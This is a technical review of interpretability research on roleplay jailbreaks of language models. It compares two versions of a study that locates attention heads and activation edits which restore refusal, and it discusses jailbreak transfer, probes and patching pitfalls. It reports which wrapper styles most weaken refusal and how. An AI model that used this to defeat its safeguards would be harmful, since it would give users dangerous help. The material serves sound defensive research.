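Only the scenario contrast corresponds directly to one of the twelve additions in the October version, U → SU. The complete-wrapper contrast changes the scenario framing, the position of the request and the cue for the answer together, so it doesn't measure any single component. Both sides of that contrast include the task and rules, and the scenario contrast holds the suffix constant. None of the three contrasts therefore isolates the suffix, which had the largest share of HC in the October version, although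 Chowdhury and colleagues recorded responses to prompts with and without it.

The edits also differed. Write $h$ and $b$ for the average assistant-start states on harmful and benign requests. The August version subtracted a scaled copy of

$$r_S = \big(h^{SU} - b^{SU}\big) - \big(h^{U} - b^{U}\big),$$

while the October version adds a scaled copy of

$$v = h^{U} - h^{SU}.$$

Suppose adding the scenario moves the harmful states 5 units along some direction and the benign states 3 units. The August vector then has a length of 2 along that direction and the October vector a length of 5, because only the August formula subtracts the shift that harmful and benign requests share.

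The table compares the results that the two versions share. The first two rows average Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks, and the August values in those rows were calculated for this report from the published results. The other rows cover only AdvBench. All values are in percentage points of HC.

| Measurement | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario text added, with suffix | +36.3 | +39.4 |
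| Persona–scenario interaction, no suffix | +18.8 | +27.4 |
| Scenario edit in Llama | −57.5 | −54.5 |
| Scenario edit in Gemma | −40.4 | −71.7 |
| Scenario edit in Qwen2.5 | −27.1 | −36.5 |

The scenario's effect on behaviour is nearly the same in the August and October versions, and its internal edit lowers HC in every model in both. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on one definition of the edit, although the two versions share many requests. The size of the edit's effect is less stable and nearly doubles in Gemma. This difference has several possible causes because the versions differ in several ways. The August version averaged four wrappers, chose the block and strength separately for each, and used only requests that the model refused when plain and answered harmfully in the full wrapper. The October version averages two wrappers and two blocks over the reserved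 requests.

Removing the shared part of the scenario's effect did not make the August edit selective for harmful requests. Averaged over both benchmarks and all four wrappers, the edit raised refusals of benign requests by 41.4 points in Llama and 35.1 in Gemma. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests rose less, by 25.1 points, but they had less room to rise because Gemma already refused many of those requests.

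The biggest change is in the interpretation. The August version concludes that its findings support a "safety-relay account", in which roleplay weakens the influence of recognised harm on the answer. The October version keeps the same HR and RT measurements but says they do not isolate a failure of information transfer, and it leaves open whether the edits work through the contrast that RT measures. It also acknowledges close precedents for separating harm from refusal by position, whereas the August version presents the study as the first component-resolved causal account of roleplay.

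Another conclusion in the August version was that the complete-wrapper and scenario effects "largely converge" on structure that the model uses for ordinary refusal. The October version's summary of its evidence doesn't mention that analysis. It lists replacements of states, modules and heads instead, along with negative tests of what the sites do and how they depend on each other.

The two versions also describe some behavioural figures differently. The August version reports harmful compliance of 79.0–100% under the full wrappers and says that a GPT-5.1 judge made the final labelling decisions. The October version appears to present the same figures as non-refusal rates, mostly from a word-matching screen. For Llama on HarmBench, the non-refusal rates average 89.6%, whereas the judged harmful compliance rate in the eight-construction study is 69.4%. Citing the August rates as harmful compliance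 would probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave.

### How far the result extends

The August version tested the scenario edit with all four wrappers. The table shows how much more the edit raised refusal than random vectors of equal length did, in points averaged over the three models.

| Wrapper | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 64.6 | 48.7 |
| Red-team | 57.5 | 48.5 |
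| Academic | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| Historical | 13.5 | 9.4 |

The October version tests its mean-shift edits only with the military and red-team wrappers, the two with the largest effects in August, so its averages probably overstate the scenario edit's effect across all four wrappers. The weak result for the historical wrapper also makes it risky to assume the edit would work on a fifth wrapper.

Scenario vectors also raised refusal on wrappers they were not built from, but by less. When Chowdhury and colleagues built the August scenario vector from three wrappers and applied it to the fourth, refusal rose by 28.8 points in Llama, 27.0 in Qwen2.5 and 18.3 in Gemma. Vectors from the target wrapper itself raised it by 51.4, 29.8 and 25.1 points, partly because their block and strength were tuned for that wrapper. The persona–scenario interaction vector did not transfer in Llama, where it raised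 refusal by 13.3 points on its own wrapper but lowered it by 12.0 on others.

Any vector that pushes towards refusal could transfer this way, so the transfer doesn't establish that the wrappers share a scenario mechanism. In a separate August test with fixed settings, the scenario edit raised refusal by 27.7 points. The part of the edit along the model's ordinary refusal direction raised refusal by 25.3 points on its own, and a vector in that direction with the same length as the whole edit raised it by 35.9 points. The rest of the edit raised refusal by 10.0 points on average, but it had almost no effect in Llama or with the historical wrapper.

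The October version also extends the study to three new settings. In each, it measures behaviour and the harmful–benign contrast but makes no patches or other edits, so the results can't show that the same internal states control the answer.

The first is Qwen3-14B with thinking enabled, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Under the wrappers, HC was 91.6% on AdvBench, compared with 97.4% with thinking off, and almost unchanged on HarmBench (88.6% compared with 88.9%). Thinking mode had a longer output limit, 1,536 tokens instead of 256, so the small difference on AdvBench doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Plain prompts still had the extra system message.

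RT was low with thinking on and off, but for different reasons. On AdvBench, the contrast at the assistant start shrank less with thinking on but turned further from the reference. It kept 38% of its length, compared with 20% with thinking off, and its cosine with the reference was 0.14, compared with 0.29. With thinking on, the assistant-start tokens come before the reasoning, so the model is about to write a thought, not an answer or a refusal. A patch there would test how the wrapper affects the start of the reasoning. Testing the final decision would also require patches at the end of the reasoning.

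In Llama-3.1-70B, the red-team wrapper raised HC on AdvBench from 2.5% to only 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the wrapped requests. As in the smaller models, RT was lower for requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance (0.067) than for those the model kept refusing (0.174), while HR was similar (0.741 and 0.784). These scores average all blocks instead of the last quarter, so their sizes aren't comparable with those for Llama-3.1-8B. There is also no reason to expect the head numbers found in the smaller model to match heads in this one.

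The last extension used automatically written roleplay prompts in a style based on GUARD, an earlier method. Each of 50 AdvBench requests had three candidate prompts, and at least one succeeded for 46–62% of requests, depending on the model. In the successful cases, HR was 0.88–0.94 and RT was 0.05–0.09, so the contrast also weakens outside the four hand-written wrappers. But the results include no failed prompts, and in the main study most of the contrast disappeared even when the model kept refusing. Without failed prompts for comparison, a low RT is weak evidence of why these prompts worked.

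### Whether different attacks share a mechanism

A repair based on roleplay would be more valuable if other types of jailbreak worked in the same way. To test for common features, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and ran them on five open models (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*). They trained probes on the model's state at the prompt's last token to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

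The probes' accuracy on new prompts of the types used in training was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful types and left one out of training at a time. Accuracy on the missing type typically averaged below 70%, and was often worse than guessing. The probes transferred better in Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

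Another possible explanation is that the probe identifies the attack type and predicts that type's usual result. Success rates differ widely between attack types (in Ministral, the median was 26% and the highest above 90%), so a probe could score well this way. Such a probe would fail on a new type even if all the attacks disabled refusal in the same way. Balancing successes and failures within each attack type before training would remove this shortcut.

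Edits have given different results from probes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a vector from one type of jailbreak stopped most successful jailbreaks of other types. The two results are compatible if attacks begin in different ways but all depend on weakening refusal at the end. A probe has to detect what each attack does to the prompt's representation, whereas an edit can stop the attack just by strengthening refusal. Chua and colleagues also found that different attacks suppress different signals, which suggests that attacks do begin in different ways.

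*JailbreakScope* (He and colleagues, 2026) examines how jailbreaks affect a model's internal representations and safety circuits during generation. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, it relates changes in circuit activity to shifts in the representations. Following the model as it writes its answer could reveal differences between attacks that look alike at the start of the assistant's turn.

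A more direct test would use the heads that the roleplay study found in Llama. Researchers could choose requests that Llama refuses when asked plainly but answers under an attack unrelated to roleplay. They could then copy those heads' outputs from the plain run into the attacked run, and do the same with many random groups of heads for comparison. If the selected heads restored refusal much more often than the random groups, that would be evidence that both kinds of attack work through these heads. If they did no better, their role would probably be specific to roleplay, or even to the red-team wrapper.

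## Why a located effect is not yet an explanation

Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in block 15 with their outputs from a run without the scenario lowered Llama's harmful compliance (HC) by 56.2 points. This shows that the heads affect compliance on these prompts, but not what they respond to or how their output leads to a harmful answer.

### Four claims about a site

A statement that a site "explains" a component's effect could mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one above it:

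- **Influence:** Changing the site's activations changes the outcome. An edit that clearly outperforms suitable controls is enough to show this.
- **Mediation:** The component changes the outcome by changing the site. To show this, the experimenter has to give the site the value it would have had without the component, and compare the result with the component's whole effect.
- **Function:** The site responds to a property that one can name, such as whether the prompt asks for an action or an analysis. The response has to follow that property across different wordings and ignore other differences.
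- **Pathway:** The site acts through particular later parts of the model. Blocking those parts should remove the effect, and blocking similar parts should not.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation has an exact definition. Let $Y(s, m)$ be the HC rate when the prompt contains the scenario ($s=1$) or lacks it ($s=0$), and the site has the output it produces with the scenario ($m=1$) or without it ($m=0$). Ordinary runs give $Y(1,1)$ and $Y(0,0)$, and patching gives the two mixed cases. The scenario's total effect then splits into two parts:

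$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{direct}}.$$

The scenario's indirect effect is the part that passes through the site, and its direct effect is the part that takes any other route. Replacing the site's output with its output on the same request without the scenario measures the indirect effect. A mean-shift edit with a strength of 2 or 4 doesn't measure it, because the edit moves the state well past its no-scenario value.

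Inserting the heads' outputs into U measures a different quantity, $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$, the site's effect when the rest of the prompt has no scenario. The two measures agree only if the site's effect doesn't depend on the other routes. For the scenario heads they were 56.2 and 20.5 points, so there is no single mediated effect to report.

Calculating the share of the scenario's effect that the heads carry requires the total effect, which is Llama's HC in SU minus its HC in U. Its HC in SU was about 71.7%, but its HC in U is unreported. Two guesses for that rate were used earlier. If it is 4.5%, the total effect is 67.2 points and the direct effect is 11.0. If it is 26.4%, the total effect is only 45.3 points and the direct effect is −10.9, so the heads carry more than the whole effect and the scenario's other routes reduce compliance. Reporting the baseline for U would show which case holds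 without any new patching.

Chowdhury and colleagues also leave open whether the heads act through the harmful–benign contrast behind refusal transfer. One could test this by copying the heads' outputs while holding each assistant-start state's component along the contrast at its unedited value. If the heads act through the contrast, most of the edit's effect should disappear. The repair edit can't test this, because strengthening refusal can stop a jailbreak however the jailbreak works.

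### Do the scenario heads separate acting from analysing?

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the scenario heads respond to whether a prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it. They wrote three pairs of instructions, each with an action wording and an analysis wording, and kept the request and the rest of the wrapper the same. On 32 development requests, Llama refused every prompt with an action wording but gave harmful answers 53.1–81.2% of the time with the analysis wordings.

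Copying the heads' outputs from the action runs into the matching analysis runs lowered HC by 43.8 points in one pair and 59.4 in the other two. Copying the outputs of random heads changed it by at most 3.1 points. So far this is what the hypothesis predicts.

The hypothesis also predicts that copying between two analysis wordings will have no effect, but two such transfers changed HC by −12.5 and +25.0 points, or a net 4 and 8 requests out of 32. The larger change is more than half the size of the smallest effect attributed to the difference between acting and analysing. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the heads are sensitive to the instructions but that their effect doesn't cleanly match the type of instruction.

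The heads might also carry a general tendency to refuse or comply, with no special connection to acting or analysing. Llama refused all the action prompts, so every donor run in the main test would have ended in a refusal. The transfers between analysis wordings could fit this account too, because HC differed by up to 28 points between those wordings and the heads may have passed on some of the donor prompt's tendency.

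Harmless requests would make a better test, because the model should answer both wordings. Copying the heads' outputs would support the proposed function if it turned a set of instructions into an analysis. If it changed nothing, the heads probably have more to do with refusal. The suffix would also need rewriting to remove its simulation language.

### Looking for the pathway

Chowdhury and colleagues use restoration to test whether one site acts through another. Suppose site A comes before site B. They copy A's output from the donor run into the recipient run. This would normally change B's output, but they hold B at its output from the unedited recipient run. If A acts mainly through B, the edit should lose most of its effect. They repeat the test with control sites in place of B, because holding any later site fixed might weaken the edit.

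For the suffix, they suspected that the block-10 MLP acts through the three selected heads in block 12. On 32 checking requests, copying the MLP's output lowered HC by 40.6 points. The reduction was the same when the selected heads were held fixed, and it fell to 34.4 points, a difference of two requests, when random heads were held fixed instead. The test therefore does not support a pathway from the MLP to the selected heads.

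Some overlap between the effects of the MLP and the heads was unavoidable, so overlap alone doesn't show that they are connected. Their separate reductions add up to 75 points, but HC in SU was only about 72% on the reserved requests and can't fall below zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues' search for later sites that might receive the scenario heads' output was also inconclusive. They copied the heads' outputs while holding one later module fixed, and the table gives the resulting change in HC on 32 development requests.

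| Module held fixed | Role in the test | Change in HC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −40.6 |
| Block-15 MLP | Suspected receiver | −28.1 |
| Block-20 MLP | Suspected receiver | −28.1 |
| Block-20 attention | Suspected receiver | −40.6 |
| Block-26 MLP | Suspected receiver | −40.6 |
| Block-16 MLP | Control | −28.1 |
| Block-19 MLP | Control | −34.4 |
| Block-19 attention | Control | −40.6 |
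| Block-27 MLP | Control | −40.6 |

Holding the MLP in block 15 or block 20 fixed weakens the edit by 12.5 points, but so does holding the control MLP in block 16 fixed. This rules out a claim that the suspected MLPs are special. The heads may still act through them, because the control MLPs also come after the heads and could carry part of the same effect. The pattern would make sense if several MLPs each passed on a little of the effect.

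Holding groups of later MLPs fixed together would test that possibility. Holding every later module fixed at the assistant-start tokens would leave only the heads' direct contribution to the first token's scores. If the edit still worked, there would be little need to look for a receiver to explain how the answer begins.

### Backup and correction in later layers

A null result can also occur because later layers compensate for the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements. It used "direct" and "total" to describe the effects of a layer instead of a piece of the prompt. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's score through the residual stream alone. Its total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter replaces that output with one from another prompt and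 lets all later layers respond.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement removes the layer's direct contribution and might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the correct answer than before. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less after the replacement.

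The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain it. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later layer replaces only the lost contribution to the score or also the information that other layers would have used.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a related process in ordinary runs, where there is no edit to compensate for. It compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. If two contributions have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second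 cancels a fifth of the first.

Layers further apart did not show this pattern on average. In OLMo 7B, an open model with public checkpoints, it appeared only about a fifth of the way through training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. In causal tests, a layer adjusted the strength of its correction to the strength of the preceding layer's contribution.

This could especially affect edits at the assistant start. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens with the most corrections include the word "assistant" and the double line break, which are two of the model's four assistant-start tokens. An edit that strengthens one block's contribution there may prompt a larger correction in the next block, so the change in the response would reflect both the edit and the correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections help explain why steering often needs very strong edits. They could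 be one reason for the strengths of 2 to 4 in the roleplay study, though nobody has tested this.

### Dormant pathways

Patching a single direction can also make a site look important when it normally plays no part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

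Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first changes with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5. The hidden states are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Now patch only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units:

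$$\tilde{h} = (1,0,1) + \big[(4,0,4) \cdot v\big]\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the donor's answer. The patch has succeeded without changing the unit that normally carries the input. The first unit differed between the two runs, and the patch turned that difference into activity in the second unit, which changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop before naming the person John hands something to, where the right completion is "Mary". They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that would make the model prefer the other name. The table shows how much of the original logit difference between the names each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

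| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot by itself influence the output. Patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found working directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

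Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the faithful direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject the faithful direction.

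The 20% figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the shortened vector keeps the full effect when rescaled to that length. But so does the misleading direction, because in a network with a single output, every direction that has any effect shares the same connected part. The example therefore can't show whether the test works. The difference between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2 is better evidence that it does.

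Wu and colleagues also question the strength of the GPT-2 result, since patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. The percentage change in logit difference can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues argue that removing half is still a lot for one component, because a model usually combines several to produce a signal.

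The two sides largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patches changed the answer about 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They mainly disagree about whether to call the MLP result an illusion or a fact about how the network represents information. The purpose of patching a jailbreak is to find out what the wrapper did on an ordinary run, so a pathway that only the patch activates is the wrong answer, whatever it is called.

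### States the model never produces

Mean-shift edits can activate unused pathways too. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if any unit is active. One kind of class-A input activates the first unit, and the other kind activates the second. The two kinds of class-B input activate no units. None of these inputs activates the third unit.

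Adding the average difference between the classes moves both kinds of class-B input into class A. For one kind, the edit works by activating the first unit, as some real class-A inputs do. For the other, it works by activating the third unit, which no real input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would count both results as successes.

Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited state back into the region between real class-A states and checking whether the effect survives. In their example, this removes the false success but also the genuine one, because the point halfway between the two kinds of class-A state activates none of the units. Losing the effect therefore does not prove that the pathway is unused. Checking which units the edit activates distinguishes the two cases.

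An unnatural state can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the edit, the context value would have to exceed 1 to produce class C. Similarly, a roleplay edit that works well with one wrapper could cause odd behaviour with another.

Grant and colleagues trained directions for patching with a penalty for pushing the edited states outside the natural distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to real ones without reducing the patches' success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, directions that produced less natural states transferred less well to classes they weren't trained on, and the states' distance from natural ones accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer. The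 penalty lowers the risk of activating unused pathways but doesn't remove it.

Other tools look for unnatural states after the fact. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far each patched activation lies from the average of normal ones:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. By default it flags any activation with $D$ above 2. It calls a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and harmless otherwise.

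The default threshold looks much too low for activations with many dimensions. If activations follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, a typical one has a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$. The output of one Llama head has 128 dimensions, so even unedited outputs would usually score about 11. Classifying patches by the size of their effect is also a problem, because any flagged patch that works well then counts as harmful. Liu and Chen found that distance is a poor guide to whether an edit used the wrong mechanism, which is another reason to treat these flags as signs that a patch needs further checks.

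### Different explanations for the same results

Even perfect patching would not settle some disagreements about mechanism. Wu and colleagues give the example of a computation of $x - x + x$. Suppose three units hold $x$, with weights +1, −1 and +1. One explanation is that the first unit carries the value and the other two cancel, and another is that the third unit carries it and the first two cancel.

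With a recipient input of 1 and a donor input of 5, patching the first unit gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$, and patching the other two together gives $1 - 5 + 5 = 1$. The first explanation predicts both results. By symmetry, the second explanation passes the equivalent tests. More patches of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations, because both describe the same arithmetic and differ only in how they group the terms.

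Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their three-unit network. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer puts the misleading direction in the place of the faithful one. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Since attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, an explanation that keeps such components separate is usually simpler.

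The ambiguity gets worse when the experimenter can choose how to map a network's states onto the variables of an explanation. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can match a network to any causal account. Successful patches through such a mapping would be weak evidence for the account. The roleplay edits avoid this extreme form of the problem because they copy outputs or add vectors.

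The roleplay study has weaker evidence for what a site does. The scenario heads could respond to fictional framing, to particular wordings, or to whatever makes the model likely to refuse, and the replacement results on the reserved requests fit all three. But these explanations make different predictions. If the heads respond to fictional framing, harmless stories should change their outputs in a similar way. If they carry a general tendency to refuse, they should also pass the proposed test on attacks unrelated to roleplay.

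### What to check for each kind of edit

Replacing whole outputs is the edit least prone to the dormant-pathway problem, because it copies every direction together, so parts of an output that normally cancel still do. Backup, in which later layers compensate for the edit, is a greater concern. An experimenter can check for it by measuring each later layer's direct effect before and after the replacement. If a layer's contribution grows, the experimenter can repeat the edit while holding that layer's output at its original value. If the edit then has a stronger effect, the layer had been compensating. Copied outputs can also create unnatural combinations with the rest of the prompt, especially when an experimenter edits several sites at once.

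The main worry with mean-shift edits is that they produce unnatural states. In the roleplay study, every request has a real state without the component, so an experimenter can copy in that state at the same block and compare the result with mean shifts at strengths of 1 and above. If only the stronger shifts restore refusal, the effect probably comes from overshooting. It would also help to record which MLP neurons leave their range in real runs, and to test whether returning them to that range cancels the effect.

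Feature-level edits such as LOCA are the most vulnerable to dormant pathways and rival explanations, because they change single directions and search many candidates for ones that work. However, LOCA operates on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the dormant-pathway illusion less likely. Researchers can test for rival explanations by excluding the features LOCA selects and running the search again. If a different set restores refusal just as easily, the original set is one of several possible explanations of the jailbreak. Kumar and Ahuja's result with randomly matched tokens suggests that this may happen often.
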